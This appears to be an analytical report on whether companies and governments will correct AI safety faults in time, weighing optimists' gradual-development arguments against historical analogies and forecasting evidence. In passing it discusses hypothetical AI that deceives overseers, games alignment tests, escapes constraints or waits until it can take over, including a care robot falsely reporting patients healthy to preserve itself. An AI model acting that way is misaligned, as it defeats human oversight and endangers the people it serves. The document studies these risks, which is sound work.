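# Will institutions deal with AI safety problems? Evidence from how they have handled comparable problems

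## The claim that institutions will fix AI safety problems as they appear

AI safety studies how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, including harm that nobody intended. One of its central worries is that future systems that outperform people at most tasks might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers never meant to give them. Such systems might also mislead or resist anyone who tried to correct them. The danger depends both on the technology and on how people respond when a system shows a fault. Developers might find the cause and remove it, or they might just adjust the system until the fault no longer shows and keep selling it.

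Some researchers think developers and governments are likely enough to correct dangerous AI faults in time that catastrophe is improbable, even without further work by people who worry about it. Others expect superficial fixes, or none. In this report, "institutions" means companies, government bodies, professional communities and international organisations that can act on a safety problem. An institution responds adequately if it removes or greatly reduces a hazard before the hazard causes the serious harm that people expected from it. This standard is demanding, since even a good law would fail it if passed after the catastrophe.

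### The argument from gradual development

In 2019 AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, interviewed five researchers who were relatively hopeful about advanced AI: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. Asya Bergal (2020) reported in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that all five seemed to expect AI to improve without a sudden leap. Christiano, Gleave and Shah also thought that people would probably fix problems as they came up. This was the main reason for hope for Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. Bergal noted that little of the reasoning relied on technical knowledge. She thought economists or sociologists might be better than safety researchers at judging whether researchers will stop and repair a broken system.

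Shah set out the argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). His argument assumes that AI will progress gradually, without sudden jumps. He pictured a system twice as capable as a human, followed by systems three and four times as capable, and thought it unlikely that a developer would go from the first to one ten thousand times as capable within a few months. If progress is gradual, AI systems will fail in ways humanity survives before any can cause extinction. Some of these failures will be warning shots, meaning harmful or alarming events, short of catastrophe, that reveal a larger risk. Developers will see them and have reason to act, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. So they will correct the cause of each failure before a more capable system can repeat it on a larger scale.

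Shah applied the same reasoning to deception. He could hardly imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people, since people who saw the danger coming would switch the system off. But he would be very surprised if the first serious deception led to extinction. He expected that some system would visibly withhold information well before then, and that somebody would investigate why.

Christiano had made a similar argument some years earlier. Luke Muehlhauser's *Elites and AI* (2013) quotes him as expecting that before people face each harder problem of controlling AI, they will have faced slightly easier ones, where failure would have done only slightly less harm. He added that as long as control remains unsatisfactory, developers gain about as much economically from improving it as from making their systems more capable.

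When the interviewers asked Shah how likely things were to go well by default, he reluctantly said 80 to 90%, then about 90%, and added that 90 felt far too confident. He was estimating the probability that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, given no further intervention by current longtermists (people who put great weight on the far future, and who do or fund much of the work on AI risk). He imagined that the safety field vanished but its existing results remained, as did conscientious AI researchers outside it. He had not yet adjusted the figure for what other researchers believed. He also left out other routes to disaster, such as a slow handover of the economy to AI systems until people no longer have much say in it.

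He had two further reasons for hope: he expected more capable systems to become easier to interpret, and he doubted that they would pursue one fixed objective in the way the classic arguments for AI risk assume. The 90% is therefore also not his probability that institutions respond adequately. Gradual development and the behaviour of developers still weighed the most, as his other estimate makes clear. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of "doom" at roughly 70%, perhaps more, though he endorsed this figure even less than the rest. Together, the two estimates limit how likely he could have thought sudden development was. If its probability is *p*, it contributes 0.7*p* to the total risk. Since the total is about 0.1, *p* can be at most one in seven, even if gradual development carries no risk.

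Shah gave fairness as an example of a community dealing with a fault. Someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair, and researchers then did a great deal of work on fairness. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right for society because the benefits outweighed the unfairness. The example shows that researchers noticed a fault and worked on it without a catastrophe to push them. It gives weaker support to the rest of his argument, because a lot of research does not show that the fault was fixed, and Shah did not say how much fairer the systems had become. Society could also tolerate unfair systems while researchers worked on them, but it could not take the same approach to a system capable of causing extinction.

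### Reasons for doubt

Shah predicted that people who disagreed with him would accept that weaker systems fail first but deny that developers learn from the failure. They would expect developers to make a surface fix, which stops the visible symptom of a fault but leaves its cause in place. For example, if a model lies to its users, the developer might train it on the questions that exposed the lying until it answers them honestly. The model may then be honest, or it may just have learned to recognise those questions. According to Bergal, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, expect roughly this kind of surface fix. They also expect human-level AI to arrive fast, possibly in a single jump. Shah said he did not know why their intuitions differed from his.

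Both sides can cite events from 2026. After a wave of incidents involving misaligned models, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, to improve safety, as an optimist would have predicted. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objected that it is hard to tell whether the companies' training has only taught their models to game the tests of alignment. If outsiders cannot tell whether a company has fixed the underlying problem, they learn little from the fact that it responded.

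Competition gives developers a reason to choose whichever is quicker. The economist James Miller, whom Muehlhauser also quoted, described a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both would be safer if both went slowly, but each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. Miller compared companies to a bettor at a racetrack who thinks a horse's odds of winning are too small to justify a bet, then reads in the small print that the world ends if the horse loses. He now bets everything he has, because if the horse loses he will have no use for the money anyway.

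Shah called the worry about competition "somewhat untrue" when the interviewers raised it. He did not expect anyone to race ahead with no thought for safety, because a country that destroys the world also destroys itself. He also denied that the race has a finish line, saying that each gain in capability shifts the balance of power a little. He would have been surprised if the first human-level system gave its owner anything close to a decisive advantage. Hanson likewise called Miller's assumptions extreme in a reply.

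This answer is good if the prize for winning is modest and the people in charge believe in the danger. But the prize is modest only if development is gradual, which the rest of Shah's case also assumes, so the answer gives that case no independent support. And a company that thinks the risk is negligible has no reason of its own to slow down. Shah partly conceded this when he supposed that MIRI's researchers might say that AI researchers were not paying attention, or had motives for ignoring the issue, instead of calling them unconscientious.

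Some faults may not appear early enough for anyone to fix. Bergal asked Shah about developers who mistake a deceptive failure for an ordinary one and then release a larger version of the same system. Shah thought it would be strange if nobody investigated, but conceded that he had no particular argument why it could not happen. Gleave was hopeful too, but in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* he said that several unsolved technical problems could plausibly occur without much advance notice. He thought the AI research community was almost obsessed with flashy results, and did not expect it to concentrate on reliable systems until strong commercial or outside pressure forced it to. The cryptographer Wei Dai, also in Muehlhauser's collection, described a future in which capability and apparent control advance steadily together until, at some threshold, a system escapes its constraints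 and people rush to slow AI down too late.

*Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (Muehlhauser, 2013) asked whether people could trust the world's elite decision-makers to handle human-level AI without special efforts. Muehlhauser, who worked at MIRI, set out an argument for hope that he did not endorse, and credited its structure to Carl Shulman. Its first premise is that if visible signals precede advanced AI, elites will probably take safety measures, as they did against asteroids. The second is that visible signals probably will precede it, because performance in vision, speech and games has mostly risen along smooth curves. The third is that if elites take safety measures, the measures will be enough.

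He doubted each link in the argument. He wrote that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and he listed the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War among their failures. He thought there was a more than 10% chance of no visible signals, and he expected the safety measures to fall short. Even if each of three links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all three holding would be only about half. In *Elites and AI* he answered his own question with "probably not", but he thought it deserved more investigation and warned that the opinions he had gathered were not strong evidence.

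### The optimists in 2026

Shah now heads alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, and he has kept much of his optimism. Rob Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, which released the interview in June 2026. Shah had found no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, although he thought it plausible enough to justify his career. He still expected people to foresee many of the problems and act on them. But he took little comfort from the good behaviour of current models, because the problems that first worried him, such as supervising a system whose reasoning people cannot follow, have mostly not arrived.

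He also described a gap in the argument from early failures. At some point AI systems become strong enough to take over, and a system that knows where that point lies could behave well until it gets there. Techniques that developers refined on weaker systems would have to keep working on the stronger ones, and developers would have no chance to test this beforehand.

Shah's account of life inside a developer helps explain how a company can make the surface fixes that pessimists predict even when its staff want to do better. In the highlights that Wiblin published, Shah advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than as adversaries. He said the companies do care, but a model like Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and a safety change can upset others in ways nobody predicted. So a company can make only a few safety improvements at a time.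 When a fault appears in a released model, engineers mostly adjust filters outside the model instead of changing the model, because they can update filters quickly and aim them at specific prompts. Shah acknowledged that filters will not solve everything. They often leave the cause of the fault in place.

Rapid AI progress could also leave regulators and legislatures less time to respond to problems. Shah expects capability to rise smoothly relative to the computing power and labour that go into it, but if AI systems take over much of AI research, those inputs could grow so fast that capability rises very quickly in calendar time. He had already said in 2019 that gradual progress need not be slow. He thinks AI could speed up technical safety research about as much as it speeds up other AI research, but he is much less sure that it will do the same for governance.

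Shah seems to have shifted on competition. In September 2026 he and Anca Dragan published an essay with the DeepMind Institute on preserving "reasoning transparency", people's ability to read the reasoning a model writes out and check it for scheming. The essay reported a worrying decline in this transparency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story. Shah and Dragan thought that competitive pressure might weaken companies' incentive to improve transparency, and that regulation could help. This worry is narrower than one about an all-out race, but it is still about companies letting a safety property slip because of their rivals.

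Christiano's outlook has darkened much further. He worked on OpenAI's safety team in 2019, and in 2026 he joined the board of its foundation. Paul Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reported from Christiano's lectures in Toronto that November that he considers an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him about the coming year alone, he said the risk looked more like 10% than 1%. Much of his alarm is about speed, since he sees roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down. Some of it is about institutions, and he told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond appropriately.

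### What would count as evidence

In 2019, Christiano and Shah both said what might change their minds. Christiano said he knew little about the relevant institutions, and thought he could learn "by observing how well they solve analogous problems", by studying their structure, or by getting to know people's views better. He also wanted to see whether future AI systems become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight (Bergal, 2019, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*). Shah mentioned historical case studies of how people have dealt with new technologies, and analyses of how AI researchers think about and handle problems.

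Historical evidence and evidence about AI researchers have opposite weaknesses. A historical case is finished, so anyone can check whether the response came in time and whether it worked. But other people made the decisions, about another hazard. Its relevance depends on whether it shares with AI safety the features that determine whether institutions respond, and someone who takes fossil fuels as the closest parallel will draw different conclusions from someone who takes nuclear power. Studies of AI researchers concern the right people and technology, but they can't show the outcome, because nobody has yet had to repair a system capable of causing extinction. Bergal suggested looking at recent cases in which people in technology, especially machine learning, corrected faults against their short-term financial interest. Muehlhauser had asked for historical cases in 2013, with candidates including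 nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, chlorofluorocarbons and the Spanish flu, and MIRI's own case studies followed.

No single study of either kind can test the optimistic claim whole. It is more useful to ask:

1. Do institutions respond to signs of serious danger at all?
2. Do they respond in time, and to the cause?
3. Do they apply the lessons of one problem to a different one?

Evidence that institutions acted on past problems is not enough to show that they will fix AI safety problems as they appear, though a consistent record of inaction would count heavily against that claim. Fairness research and a filter that blocks a troublesome prompt both count as responses. Whether a response was adequate depends on when it came and what it changed, and both are harder to establish than whether somebody acted. Timing matters more for AI than for most hazards if AI progress can be both smooth and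 fast, because a response that took ten years and counted as a success elsewhere might come several generations of models too late.

The faults of strong AI systems may differ in kind from those of weak ones, so it matters whether lessons from weak systems carry over. Shah's argument depends on developers learning something from a chatbot's failures that still holds for a system able to hide its aims and wait. Institutions that promptly fix each fault they see, but draw no wider conclusion from it, would have a good record until such a system appeared.

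## How a past case can count as evidence about AI

People who argue from history treat the outcome of a similar problem as evidence of how AI will go. MIRI's researchers drew up six criteria of similarity for choosing such problems. But even a well-chosen case should change a careful reader's view only by a limited amount, which can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### How far one case should move an estimate

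Call H the hypothesis that institutions usually respond adequately, and imagine someone who gives it a probability of 50%. Suppose a past problem of the right kind would have ended in failure with probability 0.2 if H is true and 0.6 if H is false. A historian then reports that the institutions failed. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives H a new probability of

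(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

The failure was three times as likely if H is false, so even odds become three to one against, or 25%. A success would have moved the estimate less, to 67%, because success is only twice as likely if H is true (0.8 against 0.4). These numbers are invented, and the result depends on their ratio. If the problem was so hard that even good institutions would have failed half the time, the same failure would lower the probability of H only to about 45%.

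The calculation also assumes that the case is relevant to AI. Suppose the chance of that is only 50%. An irrelevant case would have had the same probability of failure, say 0.4, whether H is true or false. Averaging over the two possibilities, the chance of a failure is 0.3 if H is true and 0.5 if it is false. The probability of H then falls only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%, which is halfway between the starting estimate of 50% and the 25% that would follow from a case known to be relevant.

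Several independent cases can be much stronger evidence than one. Three independent, fully relevant failures would turn even odds into 27 to one against H, a probability below 4%. But historical cases are seldom independent. Three failures by one regulator under one weak law are closer to one failure counted three times, and one failure lowers H only from 50% to 25%.

The same doubt about relevance may also apply to all the cases. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI differs too much from earlier technologies for any of their records to apply. Then no number of historical failures should lower the probability of H below 25%, unless the failures themselves are some evidence that the record does apply.

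### Which cases enter the record, and how to score them

Selection bias arises when cases enter a study because of how they turned out. Suppose a reader finds ten case studies, six of successes and four of failures. If historians are equally likely to write up either outcome, institutions succeed 60% of the time. If historians are twice as likely to write up a failure, the four failures should count as two, and the true success rate is 75%. If they are twice as likely to write up a success, the true rate is about 43%. The reader therefore needs to know how the historians chose their cases.

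In the extreme case, an author looks for a failure to illustrate a warning. The author will find one whether or not institutions usually do well, so the example should hardly change our confidence in H, however vivid it is. Historians can avoid this by choosing which problems to study before they learn how each one ended. This is difficult because many of the best-known problems are famous for how they ended.

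Records of AI faults have a similar weakness. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, takes its entries from news reports, so it contains the incidents that journalists found worth covering. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note this in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025).

Averted disasters are the hardest cases to find, because a successful response leaves little evidence that it was needed. If engineers replace a faulty valve and the plant runs safely for thirty years, there is no inquiry and historians have no reason to study the plant. Even someone who finds the repair can't be sure that the old valve would have failed. In 1910 many people feared the approach of Halley's Comet. If a government had taken precautions against it, the records would show a warning, a prompt response and no disaster,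 just as they would if the danger had been real and the precautions had worked.

Governments also keep secret some near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. *Predicting The Past* (2025), an article in the *American Historical Review*, proposes that historians write down what they think happened where evidence is missing, along with their assumptions, and compare their answers with documents that governments later declassify. Enough of these comparisons could show whether historians tend to overestimate or underestimate how often institutions quietly prevented a disaster.

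Someone must then decide which responses were adequate, and that decision alone can determine the result. Narayanan and Kapoor list five American industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety: garments, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation. In their account, regulation ended this race to the bottom by making companies bear the costs of poor safety. All five cases count as successes if institutions only had to fix the problem eventually, but they look like failures if institutions had to fix it before it caused serious harm, because workers and customers had already been harmed for years.

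Suppose that of ten problems, institutions solved three before serious harm and four afterwards, and never solved the other three. The success rate is 30% if only solutions before serious harm count, and 70% if later ones count too. This difference is bigger than the one selection bias produced in the example above. *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* (Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, 2019) describes the same difficulty with very large projects. A funder, a project manager and the public may disagree about whether a project succeeded, and their opinions can change over the years.

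### Whether analogies predict anything

Even with a fair sample and a clear standard, the argument is useful only if similar problems have similar outcomes often enough. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested this on decisions people made in eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay claim, a sit-in by artists and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. They described each conflict in at most two pages, disguised the ones that had already happened, and gave experts three to six possible outcomes to choose from.

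Some experts picked the outcome they expected. Others had to list as many similar conflicts as they could, rate each one's similarity to the target conflict from 0 to 10, and say which of the target's possible outcomes best matched how it had ended. The researchers then ignored the expert's own opinion and used the outcome matched to the most similar conflict as the forecast.

Guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, and forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. Green and Armstrong (2004), the working version of the paper, reports that analogies were right 92% of the time on the dam, compared with 50% for unaided experts. On the takeover, analogies scored only 8% and unaided experts 0%, where guessing would have scored 25%. Unaided experts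 did better on the nurses' dispute, by 73% to 57%.

Experts who recalled one analogy were right 38% of the time, and those who recalled two or more were right 56% of the time. Accuracy in the second group rose to 60% when the experts also had direct experience of the closest case, although this figure rests on only 23 forecasts. More years of experience in managing conflicts did not improve accuracy. In 22 cases, experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies. They were right in 25% of these cases, whereas the mechanical rule would have been right in 45%. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that, in a companion study of unaided experts, high-confidence forecasts were right less often than low-confidence ones (28% against 41%).

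The study's design may slightly exaggerate the advantage of analogies. Green and Armstrong moved 44 forecasts from experts who could not think of any analogy into the unaided group, so the experts left in the analogy group may have known more. Putting those forecasts back gives roughly 42% accuracy for analogies against 31% for unaided judgement, so the move explains little of the advantage. But Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, and they tested only eight conflicts.

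Later tests found smaller gains for people working alone. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two government schemes in an EU country: a subsidy for students' laptops and internet-safety training for parents. Experts who recalled analogies before making their own forecasts were 8.4% more accurate than those who used unaided judgement. The Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, improved accuracy by 27%. Discussing analogies face to face improved it by 54.4%, but that figure comes from a single group of five people.

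Litsiou and her co-authors gave business students a disguised description of a space mission and asked what share of its objectives it would achieve, with five ranges to choose from. Without help, 22.64% chose correctly, and 27.27% did so after recalling analogies. These percentages correspond to 12 of 53 students and 12 of 44, so the rate rose only because fewer students answered the second time. Of the groups that discussed analogies, 57.14% chose correctly, which corresponds to four of seven, though the paper describes eight groups. By then the students were seeing the question for the third time in a week, and they had laptops and internet access.

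Green and Armstrong found no benefit from collaboration, so the case for group discussion remains weak. *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies* (2011), a University of Manchester thesis, also found that structured analogies helped, but the number of analogies that experts recalled made no apparent difference. The experiments suggest that similar cases provide some information about human decisions, and that people use it badly when unaided.

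Green and Armstrong's study also suggests that anyone using analogies to argue about AI should collect several cases, rate their similarity before making a forecast, and ask people who worked on them. But the study's experts were forecasting a single decision by known parties. A forecast about AI covers many decisions by institutions that may not exist yet, so 46% probably overestimates how well analogies would do.

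### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. In reference class forecasting, the forecaster first chooses this set and finds how often the outcome occurred in it. This frequency, called the base rate, is the first estimate. The forecaster then adjusts it for whatever is unusual about the new case.

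Green and Armstrong retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that shows why the order matters. Kahneman and a small team were designing a school curriculum in Israel, and the members' predictions of how long their proposal would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40% of such teams had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought the present team was below average. The work took eight years. The experienced member had known the base rate when he made his own prediction but had not used it.

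According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), experts in psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political judgement struggled to beat simple extrapolation from base rates when they forecast changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators. Specialists hardly outperformed people from other fields, and everyone's accuracy fell the further ahead they forecast.

For AI, the difficulty is choosing which class of past cases to compare it with. Industries that once competed by neglecting safety, social media companies, and energy companies all have different records. Even nuclear technology includes several cases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 studies that compare AI with nuclear technology. Some draw on particular treaties, some on the scientists who raised early warnings, and others on the politics around President Eisenhower's "Atoms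 for Peace" speech. The review adds that AI is changing so fast that the most relevant analogy might shift before researchers have finished studying it.

A broad class of past cases includes many that resemble AI only loosely, while a narrow one may contain only one, two or three cases. Green and Armstrong's results favour a narrow class, because using the single most similar case gave 46% accuracy and four ways of pooling all the analogies gave 39 or 40%. But the difference is small, and a forecaster who is free to pick the closest case can easily pick one whose outcome supports their view. An American regulator once approved an oil refinery in Maine after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Wales, which had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. A supertanker later ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

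Base rates can also mislead when something new is growing fast. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) cites the economist Tyler Cowen's description of opinion about Covid-19 in early March 2020. "Growthers" extrapolated the spread of the virus and correctly expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that very bad outcomes were unlikely because they usually are, even if they could not say why this one would not happen. The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, admits that it chose a favourable example and that the comet scare of 1910 would support the base-raters. One case on each side is little evidence of which habit is better in general. The Covid-19 case does show that a forecaster should abandon a low base rate when there is direct evidence that the process behind it has changed.

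### Fossil fuels or nuclear power

Soon after Shah's 2019 interview, Wei Dai questioned his optimism in an online discussion, much of which was about which reference class to use for AI. Dai worried that AI developers would behave like the energy industry, a large part of which had ignored warnings about the risks of certain fuels or tried to obscure them. He thought AI would bring such huge profits and obvious benefits that any disasters along the way might seem tolerable, and that experts would probably disagree about how serious the later risks were. AI risk could then become as politically divisive as climate change, and coordination would fail. Dai also asked whether Shah instead expected AI to resemble nuclear power, with a few big accidents stalling it for quite a while, and why.

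Shah argued that fossil fuels were a poor match for AI, but not that nuclear power was a closer one. His reason was that climate change does little personal harm to the heads of energy companies, whereas extinction would kill the heads of AI companies along with everyone else. He added that there may have been no clear warning shots about the climate.

This difference closes only part of the gap between private and public interest. A chief executive who risks extinction endangers himself and eight billion other people, but he has no selfish reason to consider the others. People often accept small risks of death for money or fame, so an executive could knowingly accept a risk that the public would refuse. Dai also objected that some AI catastrophes would not affect everyone alive. For example, AI might greatly reduce the value of the distant future without killing anybody now. Shah agreed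 that, other things being equal, such outcomes were more likely, because people would care less about preventing them.

Shah's argument also depends on the danger becoming common knowledge, so that developers know of it and know that their rivals know too. Otherwise, a company that stops has no reason to expect the others to stop. According to Shah, people would have to predict that running a particular system might kill everyone, not just cause another accident. If a warning shot made this common knowledge, he expected the field to hold off building human-level AI until it had solved the problem of systems that deceive people or work against them. He thought this much agreement was achievable, since most machine learning researchers already accepted that human-level AI would be high-risk without some argument for its safety, and mainly disagreed about when it would arrive.

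Another participant doubted that a sufficient warning would come in time. Chernobyl made the public and the nuclear industry far more careful because radiation is invisible and horrifying, and because the accident cost about $100 billion. An AI system able to cause that much fear might be only slightly weaker than one that nobody could control. The field would then have many smaller warnings before a catastrophe, but none frightening enough to make people as careful.

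Shah replied that the accident could be much smaller if it made the danger plain. He imagined a care robot that reports all its patients as healthy to preserve itself, until one of them dies and someone discovers the deception. His critic answered that a badly specified algorithm had already led to worse decisions about extra care for many patients, and that Shah had not heard of it. Shah then narrowed his claim, saying he expected people to take notice if they believed that human-level AI was near and if a system caused harm knowing full well that nobody wanted it.

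This makes his prediction more precise, but it rules out most accidents that ordinary software causes, so fewer events could serve as the warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* applies similar tests and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. To work, a warning shot has to be likely to occur, come early enough for people to react, and make a strong impression. According to the essay, it is quite plausible that no event will produce an appropriate response. Shah stayed broadly optimistic in the exchange with Dai, but said a week of conversations with AI governance researchers had made him less hopeful about preventing a race.

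The exchange suggests that the technology in a past case matters less than whether the people in charge were themselves in danger and whether an accident made the larger danger obvious while there was still time to act. A study that grouped past problems by those two features would test Shah's argument much better than another comparison with nuclear power as a whole.

### Whether AI is a normal technology

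Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" offers the fullest argument that the record of earlier technologies applies to AI. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful applications and from adopting them, and argue that there is a limit to how fast organisations can change. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity still hardly showed in productivity statistics, because factories had to reorganise their buildings and their work before they gained much.

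"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. It gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. If the paper is right about the pace, institutions will have about as much time as they had with earlier technologies, and their past successes count almost fully as evidence about AI.

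Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of competition on the same history. Self-driving cars seemed to fit the pattern in 2025. Waymo had the best safety record and led the market, while Cruise had deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and was about to close. Social media did not fit, because its companies arguably neglected safety and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to the greater difficulty of tracing a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car, and to the century society has had to develop standards for transport. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Past cases can therefore also be sorted by how easily the harm can be traced to its cause.

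For accidents with civilian AI, they consider nuclear power a better analogy than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build weapons, but there was no comparable race to build power stations, because accidents hurt the country that owned the station and produced a strong backlash there. The analogy works for harms that stay local. An AI system capable of causing extinction would endanger every country, including those that regulated AI well, so a government that took the risk would bear only part of the harm.

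Narayanan and Kapoor treat that kind of catastrophe as a separate and much more speculative risk. They argue that a system that follows commands too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. This closely resembles Shah's argument from gradual development, and both arguments are weak when a system behaves well until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception a "mere engineering problem" and expect advances in AI to help people detect it.

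They also write that AI risk has "no useful reference class", so numerical estimates of it are only personal judgements. The essay can still rely heavily on history, because plenty of past cases show how companies and regulators behave when a product is dangerous, even if none can be used to estimate how often advanced AI turns against people. H concerns only the behaviour of institutions, so estimating the probability of catastrophe from evidence for H also requires an estimate of how hard the technical problem is.

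The AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users, although the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may still lack a good sepsis tool, but in one survey 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without an institution deciding that they should. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this objection, noting that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project doubts that hours measure importance, since an official can take a whole policy from a chatbot in one session.

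Its larger objection is that AI could become dangerous even if only AI companies adopt it widely. These companies are lightly regulated, skilled at using their own models and eager to use them for research. If that research produces much more capable systems, slow adoption in hospitals and factories gives no protection. Neither side predicts a sudden jump. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk in November 2025, members of the AI Futures Project describe progress as continuous but expect it to accelerate rapidly once AI automates AI research. Shah also considers this acceleration possible.

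The AI Futures Project denies that AI risk differs in kind from risks that people do try to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor had named nuclear war as a risk whose probability can be meaningfully estimated, but forecasters disagree widely about that too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40%. A base rate of one nuclear conflict in 80 years would imply a probability of about 27% over the next 25 years. That is a sensible starting point, but forecasters still have to argue about how far to move from it.

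*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is true. Narayanan and Kapoor have warned against reading "normal" as "predictable". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that the harmful effects of flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

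Neither side uses history in a way that fully fits its theory. The AI Futures Project calls AI profoundly abnormal, but to show that people prepare too late it cites climate change, the American federal debt, antibiotic resistance and the cost of housing. These are all failures chosen as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often institutions fail. It is still reasonable to think that AI is new but that legislatures and other long-standing institutions may bring their old habits to it, even though it moves much faster than anything they have handled before.

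If so, past successes lose more weight as evidence than past failures. Success against a slow and visible hazard is weak evidence that institutions can manage a fast and hidden one, while failure is stronger evidence that they can't, because AI looks harder. Shah's exception is that failure by people who were never in danger themselves is weaker evidence of what they would do if their own lives were at stake.

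## Historical case studies written to answer the AI question

Several researchers have searched history for problems that resemble AI risk, to find out how people handled them. Much of this work came from two small groups, MIRI and AI Impacts, and its depth varies widely. The researchers conducted interviews and wrote about seventy pages for each of two cases, but spent half an hour on some others.

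### MIRI's six criteria

In 2013 MIRI asked Jonah Sinick how well policy-makers had handled past events similar to the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* summarises what he found after a few cases. MIRI had committed in advance to publishing their whole email exchange, so it could not easily have dropped a finding it disliked.

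Sinick and his correspondent at MIRI settled on six features of AGI that an informative case should largely share:

1. The threat may become serious at a time that is hard to predict.
2. The world has very little experience of it by then.
3. A good outcome may require countries to solve a difficult coordination problem.
4. People may need to do a great deal of careful work beforehand to be ready.
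5. The people making policy have much to gain personally from a solution.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

The list came out of a conversation and was not based on data about which features affect how a case ends. But MIRI used it to discount a well-known failure, climate change, and a well-known success, smallpox eradication. Climate change was a poor match because its harms would fall mostly on poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers had little personal reason to act. Shah later made the same point about energy executives. Smallpox, which a global campaign eradicated in 1979, was only a partial match. The campaign required difficult coordination, but people had known the disease for millennia and several countries had already eliminated it. MIRI also ruled out solar storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, because the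 expected losses were too small. Even the highest estimate, $30 billion a year, comes to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion.

The 2008 financial crisis was a better match for AI risk, though far from perfect. Unlike AI risk, financial crises recur, preventing this one needed national rather than global coordination, and hardly anyone involved was risking their life. Sinick still called the decisions behind it "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal with AI risk successfully, because many people in power failed to foresee and prevent a crisis that hurt them.

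Sinick thought the reasons officials had failed to act could apply to AI as well. Senior officials had ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing. Some risks fell outside every agency's remit, so each agency could assume that another was responsible. He expected people who thought AI risk was large to act to save their own lives, but thought that people who considered it small might leave it to others.

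This is weak evidence. Sinick based his account on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder. Some of the people responsible for the crisis had collected large bonuses, so we can infer little from their failure about how people would behave if they expected to die.

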